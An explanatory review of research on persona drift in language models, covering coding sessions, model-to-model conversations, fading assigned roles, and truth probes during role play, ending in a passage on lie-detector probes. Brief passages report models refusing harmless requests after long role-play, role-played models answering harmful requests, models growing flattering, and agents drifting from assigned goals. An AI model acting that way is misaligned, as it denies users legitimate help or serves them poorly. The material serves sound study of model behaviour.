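Coding keeps a model close to its default Assistant persona in short conversations, but it may still affect how the model later talks about itself. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 sessions of people working with coding agents, which are chat models that read and edit files and run commands. Most sessions were software projects, and the longest contained 2,484 user messages.

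The researchers copied a session at some point, added a question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the rest of the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and number of turns. This let them compare different histories while keeping the latest message the same, which the regression on user messages did not do.

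One question asked for the model's favourite programming language. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it had no personal preferences. After part of a real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". A judge model gave 3 points for a typical cautious assistant answer and 0 for a preference without any hedging. Ding and colleagues define the drift gap as

gap = score after filler − score after the real session

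This definition of drift is narrow. Choosing Python is harmless, and the score measures how a model talks more than its whole character. Ding and colleagues do not claim that an underlying persona has changed.

Twenty-three models were asked five questions at up to 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models tested at every point, Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B had the largest gap, at 0.83. Neither a model's developer nor training in step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, produced almost no gap, so the session hadn't simply made the models worse at answering.

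A small gap between the two conditions can mean two things. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.6 in both, so it stayed cautious throughout. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 in both because it readily expressed preferences even after filler. It showed no drift by this measure only because the judge already counted its default behavior as drifted.

For four Claude models, the researchers also measured the gap early in the session:

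| Steps into the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction. Still, Sonnet 4.6's answers seem to change only after a little evidence, while Sonnet 4.5's changed almost at once. In the larger analysis of all 57 sessions, which used the newer Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Earlier text clearly matters, but its effect seems to level off early, and hours of further work add little.

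The order of events also seems to matter little. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much as the real history did. A shuffled session doesn't describe a coherent series of events, so the model can drift this way without a situation model of the project. It could be responding to the general kind of text.

Another possibility is that the non-Claude models copied Claude's voice, since all 23 models read a session in which Claude had written the replies. Sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code produced about twice as much drift in the same model as sessions from OpenAI's Codex. This fits the copying explanation, but the two sets of sessions also differed in other ways.

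The size of the effect depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so we can't conclude that Sonnet 5 drifts at all. The judges agreed better on how the models rank by drift, and some gaps are much larger than the differences between judges. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 had almost none.

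### Summaries and reminders

When a session becomes too long, coding tools replace older parts with a summary. Ding and colleagues compared answers before and after 169 such summaries and found that they did little to restore the default persona, even though they removed most of the text that caused the drift. The average gap changed by only −0.03. This makes sense if almost any coding text causes the shift, because the summary is still about coding.

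A reminder worked much better. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrated a one-line reply to a request for a computer command. The whole exchange took about 78 tokens. To find out why it worked, the researchers also tried exchanges of the same shape about other things. These are Sonnet 5's average scores in ten sessions:

| What the researchers added | Score out of 3 |
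|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Examples of short headings | 1.90 |
| Examples of unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Examples of numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, given twice without the example | 2.99 |

Between a quarter and a half of the improvement came from adding any neat, businesslike exchange. The rest depended on what the reminder said. The reminder's effect was still strong about 100 messages later.

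However, the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, and several of the questions tested for such preferences. A model that only followed the instruction would get a high score without returning to its default persona. Opus 4.1's results suggest that it did this. It scored 0.88 after filler but 2.77 with the reminder, well above its own default.

Ding and colleagues also tried steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis. This restored its position on the axis but not its answers, and the judge's scores fell slightly. They changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. Even so, the result suggests that expressing preferences after a coding session is a different kind of change from inventing Alex Carter.

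### When models talk to each other

Human users keep bringing new material into a conversation, but when two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy reads only what the other has written after an opening prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an early example that Anthropic reported in 2025. In about 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to thanking each other, and finally to symbols and very few words.

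Ko and Geiping tested whether other models have end states. They had pairs of copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted each reply into numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. Debates by different models began in a similar place, then moved apart and ended in regions typical of each model. The same happened when both copies were neutral discussants, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

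The score they use to show that these regions are separate is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and treats anything above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both sets:

score = (spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres) / spread of A

The score can therefore never be below 1. Two models with identical end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates are better evidence that a model tends to reach the same end point.

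Pairing different models provides further evidence. If s_A and s_B are the points where models A and B end up when each talks to a copy of itself, and m is where A ends up when it talks to B, then the pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, at 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.27. Models also moved in other directions, typically by about 0.8 of the distance between the two end points, so they were not simply meeting somewhere in between.

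The models' styles shifted toward those of their conversation partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more too. Partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. A model could pick up these habits just by copying earlier text in the conversation, so the results don't show that it had inferred anything about its partner or itself.

The consistent end points are harder to explain by accumulating evidence about the speaker, because a model that reads only its own text shouldn't drift systematically as that evidence accumulates. One explanation Ko and Geiping cite for the Opus 4 conversations is that each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of what it just read. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the twentieth would be about six times as effusive as the first.

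Ko and Geiping analysed the text of the debates, not the models' activations, so their analysis can't establish whether the Opus 4 conversations are connected to the mystical style that appeared when Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the Assistant. Some of the debates' end points may lie far from the Assistant, while others may be the Assistant itself after twenty turns without a human user.

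## Why do assigned roles fade in long conversations?

A chat model with an assigned role tends to drift back towards the Assistant, although a model without a role can drift away from it. Suppose a school sets up a chatbot as a tutor that teaches only by asking questions. If the role fades, the tutor starts giving students the answers. The answers may be correct, so nobody would notice anything wrong, but the students would no longer get the lesson the school planned.

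### Attention to the instruction

Early work attributed the fading to the growing distance from the opening instruction. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two copies of Llama 2 Chat its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a short program to score how well the answer followed the instruction.

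Over 200 conversations, the scores gradually fell. Each copy also began to follow its partner's instruction. Only one of the five types of instruction concerned a character. Others covered languages, answer formats and facts to remember.

The proposed mechanism depends on how the model's attention heads combine information from earlier text. For each new token, it works like this:

1. An attention head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
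2. It combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.
3. The opening instruction's share is the sum of the weights on its n tokens, π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ.
4. If later text takes a larger part of the total, π falls and the instruction contributes less to the next word.

In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the instruction stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If every token received equal attention, the share would instead fall gradually as the conversation grew. A 100-token instruction would have 10% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000. In their simplified mathematical account, the model's own words stay close to the instruction in the space of activations, while the partner's words introduce new directions that compete with it.

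This shows only that attention and obedience fall together. To test the connection, Li and colleagues raised π to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaled the other weights to match. A power of 0.5, for example, turns a share of 0.09 into 0.3. The model then followed its instruction better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. So attention to the instruction affects the output, but this doesn't show that fading attention caused the drift, because forcing a model to attend to an instruction would probably improve obedience whatever the cause.

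### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues wrote the user's side of the conversations in advance, because two chatbots talking to each other may cause each other to drift from their roles. Seven models, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash was probably the most capable, played eight fictional characters for 102 rounds. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking about a favourite book or a childhood memory. In others, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

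The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions there, which let them measure the effect of length without disturbing the conversation. A judge model also rated the replies from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character. One researcher rated 50 replies by hand, and those scores were identical to the judge's 64% of the time and within one point 94% of the time.

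Ratings fell significantly by round 7 in conversations about tasks and never recovered, while in interviews they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. Even the longest conversations fitted within the models' context limits, so the instruction was still present throughout. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

The models mostly drifted back towards how they behave without a persona. Their answers to personality questions moved away from the character's traits and towards the model's usual ones. Word patterns typical of the character, such as "Gaston" together with "fights", became rarer, while patterns such as "As an AI" became more common. By the last round, the number of patterns that distinguished answers given with a persona from those given without one had fallen by 41%.

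Fading made the models safer in one respect. At the start, models in a role answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but this gap closed. Playing the vampire Lestat, Gemma 3 first responded to a question about killing someone painfully by discussing pressure points, but it refused after 102 rounds of interview. However, interviews also made models refuse more harmless requests. As the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma 3 first answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show, but it refused after 102 rounds. Models in a role refused harmless requests more often than models without one, so they did not fully return to their default behavior.

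### Reminding a model of its role

If the instruction loses influence, repeating it should help. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared different choices of what to repeat and when. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. One of the four, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also played the friend, who listened and asked short questions. The study ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

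Some students received reminders on a fixed schedule, and others received one whenever their score had moved more than about four points from its first value. The reminder was the full description of the student, two sentences telling the model to remember that description, or a tailored instruction. A monitoring model wrote the tailored instructions by identifying symptoms that had become too weak or too strong and suggesting how to adjust them in the current exchange. The model playing the student could see each reminder only while writing its next reply.

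| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Slowing of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work. Scores had already dropped by several points by then, so even the students with tailored instructions ended well below where they started.

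Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule (adjusted p = .769). The full description worked better than the two sentences (adjusted p = .008), although this difference was not significant when Leins and colleagues analysed moderate and strong symptoms separately. The result for tailored instructions is harder to interpret, because the monitor's corrections targeted the same 18 symptoms the judges scored. Part of the decline may also be natural, since a student who has already told a friend about losing homework has less reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest four turns.

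The unprompted students were still losing symptoms when these conversations ended. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in its experiments and that reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced it. But it measured drift from a goal, and users who keep asking about a task may remind a model of its goal in a way that a friend asking about school does not.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

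In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. The agent was always on, and its software regularly sent it automatic "heartbeat" messages to check whether it had anything to do. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that these exchanges had caused the agent to gradually lose its persona. But the failure never appeared in 46 attempts with Paul's description in place, including a word-for-word replay.

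The cause was a software bug that left out Paul's description whenever a session resumed, even though the description was supplied at the start and the conversation history was still there. Fraile Navarro used this bug to separate the effect of the description from that of the history. Without the description, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third person or denying access to the chat channel, compared with none of the 20 sessions that had it. The number of heartbeats made little difference, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed.

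Removing the description did not always end the persona. The agent continued as Paul in all 20 sessions where the preceding exchange was a conversation with a person, full of material about Paul, rather than a heartbeat. After a heartbeat, restoring the missing description before the user's message prevented the failure in all ten sessions.

The loss of the persona could also be hard to see. In the original incident, the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate," and the agent went back to talking normally. The same objection worked in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, while the others said they were Claude or treated "Paul" as a label. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul.

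So an agent can have plenty of information about a persona in its context without speaking as that persona. This matters for the output link, but the study recorded only replies, so it can't show whether the network still represented Paul internally. The study also covered only one model and one software system. The software's instructions, written for a Claude assistant, stayed in place, so we can't tell how much of the return to "Claude" came from training.

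### Four explanations

Researchers have suggested several reasons for fading, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | When a role should fade | What should replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | As text accumulates after the instruction, especially the user's | Whatever the model does without the instruction |
| Pull of the trained default | When the role is unlike the Assistant | The Assistant |
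| Pressure to agree | When the user dislikes or contradicts the role | Whatever suits the user |
| Revised reading of the speaker | When the conversation looks like somebody else's | Whoever now seems to be speaking |

The last of these applies the formula for weighing possible speakers. Suppose the opening instruction makes Lestat 1,000 times more likely than the Assistant to be the speaker, and each recipe request is twice as likely in a conversation with an assistant as in one with a vampire. Ten requests shift the odds toward the Assistant by a factor of 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. Ten interview questions about life as a vampire would shift the odds toward Lestat.

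A return to no-persona behaviour fits fading attention to the instruction, or a revised reading of who is speaking, as well as it fits a pull from the trained default. A chat model that ignores its instruction will behave as it does without one. A long series of recipe requests also looks like a conversation with the Assistant, so the model may infer that the Assistant is speaking.

The fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found does not seem to require pressure to agree. Their scripted users never complained about the vampire persona and asked the next question regardless of the model's answer. Leins and colleagues suggest that a tendency to please may still make fading worse, particularly for roles that people find socially undesirable. A direct test would vary how much the user seems to like the role.

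Length alone doesn't explain fading either. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens, the character still faded more in task conversations than in interviews. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found something similar for goals. Their agents managed an investment fund and had to return to cutting emissions after a period of maximising profit. Most of the agents stuck with profit more when that period was longer. When the researchers replaced the period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of this drift disappeared.

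However, this is a weak test of Li and colleagues' version of fading attention. They expect attention to fall when the other side adds varied new text, and one endlessly repeated token adds almost none.

Arike and colleagues also kept the user's messages and replaced the agents' replies with random strings. Drift then grew with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier turns, though most of the correlations were not significant. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents are good at keeping their goals under pressure but often drift when they take over a history written by a weaker agent that had already drifted. This could be because a model infers who it is from its past behaviour, or because it only copies that behaviour.

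The experiments with Paul are the best evidence that content matters. One heartbeat caused the model to lose the persona, while one conversation with a person preserved it. But the persona description was missing from the context in these sessions, rather than far back in it, so the experiments show what a model defaults to without its instruction. They don't explain why an instruction that is still present loses its influence.

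The interview results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the speaker explanation. Models answered questions about their characters' lives and expertise less well after the interviews than before them, and the decline was about as large as after task conversations. Under the speaker explanation, a hundred answers in Lestat's voice should have been overwhelming evidence that Lestat was speaking. Fading attention explains the decline more easily, because the character's description is in the opening instruction.

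Fading attention may not be the whole problem, though, because repeating the full description just before a reply only partly restored the role in the ADHD conversations. The ratings may understate the recovery, since each covered two of the student's replies and only the first came right after the reminder.

The trained default can't be the only influence, because models sometimes take on their partner's role instead. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino et al., 2025), agents negotiated with each other as customers and sellers in over 2,500 conversations. Depending on the model and setting, an agent took on its partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations, typically after seven or more turns. For example, an agent playing a customer booking a hotel room began to talk like the seller. Having reasoning models think more did not help.

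A tendency to please and confusion about who is speaking could both cause a model to drop its assigned role. But models playing customers switched roles more often than models playing sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of business roles. The default Assistant persona may also contribute, since it resembles a helpful hotel agent more than a demanding guest.

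The explanations are compatible, and the evidence fits a combination of them better than any single one. An instruction that is still in the context seems to lose influence as the conversation grows, at a rate that depends on the topic, and the model's trained default replaces much of the lost influence. It is unclear how much each factor contributes, because nobody has yet varied all of them in the same model.

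### Roles that hold but hold back

Assigned roles don't always fade. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six recent models play characters from 40 stories, starting partway through the plot. They interviewed each character at five points about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, with a median change of zero. However, the replays lasted a median of only 18 rounds, and 17% to 34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the study's test of whether the persona was still present.

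Written descriptions seem to have mattered here too. Without a description of its character, GPT-5.5 could at first infer much of the character from the story so far, but its interview answers drifted away from the intended character as the replay went on.

Zhang and colleagues also compared characters' choices at important moments with the choices the same model made without the persona, when it had only the character's name, location and factual memories. Among characters that passed the test, the model's choice without the persona still suited that persona about three-quarters of the time. When a persona called for crossing a line, such as threatening someone or stealing, the character did something milder 20% of the time. This happened 3% of the time or less when the persona called for no more than pressing a point.

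One character, Isolde, believed that her own supremacy mattered more than any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and got full marks for her traits. Yet when the situation called for force, she backed down, and so did the model without her persona. Across all the characters, interview scores did not predict how much the persona changed the model's decisions (rank correlations between −0.22 and +0.09).

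A model's trained default behavior can limit how well it plays a role from the first scene, even when it can describe the character accurately. A late reply that doesn't match the character is therefore evidence of fading only if the model played the part better at the start.

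## Does a model in a role represent the role's beliefs as true?

Isolde affirmed her beliefs in every interview but didn't act on them, so a character's statements are a poor guide to what the network represents while it writes them. Human readers distinguish what a character believes from what is true in the story and what is true in the world. In a fantasy novel, a knight may believe that the dragon is dead while the reader knows that it is alive in the story and that dragons don't exist. A model playing the knight might make the same distinctions, or playing the part might change what it represents as true.

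A model playing Charles Darwin might say that light travels through the aether, an invisible substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed in. The network may represent this claim as false and also represent that Darwin accepts it. Or it may represent the claim as true for as long as it plays Darwin, and lose the distinction between a speaker's beliefs and the facts. The model's words would be the same in both cases. The experiments with stories about Bob and Carla showed that activations can encode what a character has seen, but the model was answering questions about the characters instead of speaking as one of them.

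### A direction for factuality

To look inside, researchers use truth probes, which are linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, made one for Google's Gemma 3 27B from yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question with each possible answer and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". A regression then found the direction that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They measured how well the direction worked on a set of questions with

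margin = Σ (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

A negative margin means that incorrect answers score higher overall.

Their first direction failed a simple test. They told the model it was opposite day and showed it two wrong answers, one of which said the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin became negative. The direction had probably captured which answer the model was supposed to give, which usually matches the truth because post-training rewards true answers. They therefore fitted a new direction using both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, so that it had to pick out the correct answer even when the model was supposed to give the wrong one.

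This control separates truth from the expected answer, but not from what the speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day still knows that the Sun is larger, so a direction that tracked the speaker's beliefs would fit all the training examples as well as one that tracked the truth.

### Two conversations

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they tested both general facts and questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

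The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. For questions related to the conversation, it reversed, so that answers the direction had marked as false now looked true. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often they were correct:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
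| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Some questions about consciousness have debatable answers, which is one reason the researchers added the chakras conversation. The model still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, so the conversations hadn't simply confused it. The drop on questions about its identity after the chakras conversation makes sense because the model had just called itself a god.

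The reversal also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma instead of replaying someone else's. A 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but weaker changes, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

### Both sides of an argument

The experiment most relevant to whether the representation depends on the speaker used a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the position of the answers on the factuality direction shifted back and forth with the role the model was playing. The topic stayed the same and both sides' arguments remained in the context, so neither the topic nor the amount of text can explain the shifts.

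Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play rather than a change in what the model knows. We would expect the swings if the direction tracks what the current speaker believes. However, the network might also be representing which answer agrees with the latest message, which it could do without representing a speaker.

Fictional stories changed the representations much less than the conversations did. A user asked for a story, the model's reply contained one, and the researchers then asked questions related to it. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had hardly any effect. One about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested had somewhat more.

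So a model can process pages about a conscious machine without coming to represent the claim of consciousness as true of itself, much as a reader can keep a story apart from the world. Hartung and colleagues found that telling people a story was fictional made no detectable difference to how they read it, but the comparison with Gemma also changed who made the claims. In the conversations, the model's own character made them, while in the stories a narrator or somebody in the plot did. Either the fictional framing or the change of speaker could explain the result, and with only two stories we can't tell which matters more.

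A model may recognise fiction without using that knowledge. *Shared Imagination* (2024) describes an experiment with passages about invented concepts. When researchers asked models directly whether a passage described a real concept, the models often recognised that it didn't. But they chose the option "the concept does not exist" much less often when answering questions about the same kind of material.

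A change of role can also partly undo the effect of a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked the model to review its replies and the model criticised them. The margin for questions about chakras moved back towards the correct answers but did not fully recover. Unexpectedly, the margin for questions about general facts fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

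None of this establishes that the factuality direction affects what the model says, because the researchers measured it after the answer was in the text. They did steer the model, but along a different direction, taken from just before the answer. This pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation.

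### Opinions that shift without a character

Models with no assigned role also change their stated opinions in long contexts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%.

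Reading had smaller effects. Models read texts of up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, and their answers to political questions generally moved towards the politics of the text. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers. The changes were smaller still when models did their own web research, at 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5. This research usually left only short excerpts and summaries in the context. Some of the smallest changes could be ordinary variation from one answer to the next.

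Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to particular arguments by removing the sentences most closely related to each question. In the cases they selected for this test, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading conservative texts, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7% without those sentences, but removing fewer had no consistent effect. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information.

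This fits the idea that a model infers what kind of person is speaking and answers other questions as that person would. But the study measured only answers and choices of action. In a debate, the model also argues for a position before it answers, so it may just be staying consistent with its own words.

### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used historical characters because it is fairly clear what such people believed and which of their beliefs were wrong. They tested ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, they wrote statements of several kinds. These are examples for Darwin:

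| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

They mainly compare the two kinds of false statement. If a role changes what the network represents as true, the claim about the aether should move towards the true statements, but the claim about the Sun should not.

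They gave the model each role in four ways:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
2. Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person without naming the character.
3. Further training used 300 answers written in the character's voice.
4. A longer process called Open Character Training started from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, then to describe itself as the character.

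The system prompt worked every time on questions about the character's name, birthplace and life, and training on 300 answers worked 98.4% of the time. The biographical facts worked only about half the time, even with all 32.

### What changed inside

The system prompt moved the probe's scores for every kind of statement towards false, even for simple truths. Absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, and Sturgeon and colleagues compared changes instead. At one layer of Llama, the score for falsehoods the character would accept fell by 0.91, while the score for other falsehoods on the same topics fell by 1.88. The relative gain for the character's own falsehoods was

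−0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97

They found a gain of this kind for all 15 characters. But the probe's raw units have no obvious meaning, so they also used a scale on which 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. On this scale, the gain from a system prompt was only 0.033 in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, and it was positive for nine of the 15 characters.

Much of the effect may also come from the period rather than the specific person. Llama's relative gain, in raw units, was 0.88 with biographical facts about the right character and 0.67 with facts from the other characters' lives. Even neutral encyclopedia facts gave a gain of about 0.33.

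Training on 300 answers moved Llama's scores for the character's falsehoods only 0.05 towards true on the calibrated scale. They ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true and acceptable to the character. Open Character Training had a larger effect, moving scores for the character's falsehoods 0.20 towards true relative to other falsehoods, compared with −0.03 for training on 300 answers. Models with emergent misalignment from training shifted even more on the falsehoods most affected.

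### Are you sure?

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models stood by what they said. They presented one of the character's false beliefs as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on 300 answers, Llama defended these beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for other falsehoods and 64.9% for truths the character accepted.

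The model sometimes backed down without dropping the role. In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues quote, it states as Darwin that the aether carries light. When challenged, it replies, still in Darwin's voice, that the question is "quite beyond my competence". An actor could improvise a similar reply without having been committed to the claim. But the real Darwin might have said much the same about physics, so such a retreat is weak evidence about what the network represents.

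After Open Character Training, Llama defended the character's falsehoods 62.3% of the time and used them in later reasoning 70.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% after the lighter training. Its rate of denying modern facts that the character's era had rejected was also 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's. So role play mostly changed what the model said, while deeper character training also changed the probe's readings.

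When challenged, the models more often defended statements that scored higher on the probe. Among the models trained on 300 answers, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements that scored one standard deviation below average to 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation for individual statements was weak (r = 0.21).

How deeply a system prompt appears to instil a persona depends on the measure. In raw units at a late layer, a system prompt gave Llama a relative gain of 0.86 for the character's falsehoods, compared with 0.56 for Open Character Training. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) reports that a two-sentence system prompt produced personas at least as deep as fine-tuning did in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which take on roles readily. A reader of their post doubted this because another study had found large differences between prompting and training when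 users tried to break the role.

### How both results can hold

A few turns of conversation reversed Gemma's representations, while a full persona hardly changed Llama's. These findings need not conflict, because they concern different kinds of claim. Gemma's representations reversed for claims connected with the conversation but not for general facts. The system prompt for Darwin gives his era, style and field but doesn't mention the aether, so claims about the aether are more like the general facts, which Gemma's conversation hadn't discussed either.

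Some of the questions put to Gemma also have answers that depend on who is speaking. A network that represents its situation well should change its answer to "Are you a large language model?" when it plays a human. But the truth about the aether or chakras doesn't depend on the speaker, so this can't explain a reversal on questions about the chakras themselves.

The two studies also placed the claims in different parts of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues read activations from the model's answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, where a model playing Darwin could treat it as another person's opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn, so placement probably doesn't fully explain why the studies' results differ. A direct test would be to have the model, playing Darwin, defend the aether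 for ten turns and to apply both probes after each turn.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a shorter exchange in which models answered for themselves. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models, including the one that Lampinen and colleagues studied, played 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The models also answered the same questions as the Assistant.

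Probes could score well on these answers just by detecting which prompt preceded them, so the researchers placed the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. In a separate test, they compared a true answer with an obedient one. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested brackets.

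These are some of the results for Llama. A score of 1 means the probe ranked every true answer above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a complete reversal.

| What the probe's training used | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
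| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, in the last row, scored at least 0.900 in both persona tests on all three models. So when a short prompt sets the role, a suitable probe can still separate true answers from false ones, even in the Gemma model whose representations reversed during conversations. It is unknown whether this also holds after a long conversation, because each test had only one question and answer.

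The new probe had the most trouble with fictional characters, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books. This might mean that the network partly represents what is true in the story. But some of these questions have less clear answers, such as whether a winged horse is a living animal.

### When a probe reads backwards

A reversed probe doesn't show that a model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and tell a rival the opposite. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so nothing in the training data determines which one the probe reads. With rivals, the two are opposites:

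expected answer = 1 − true value

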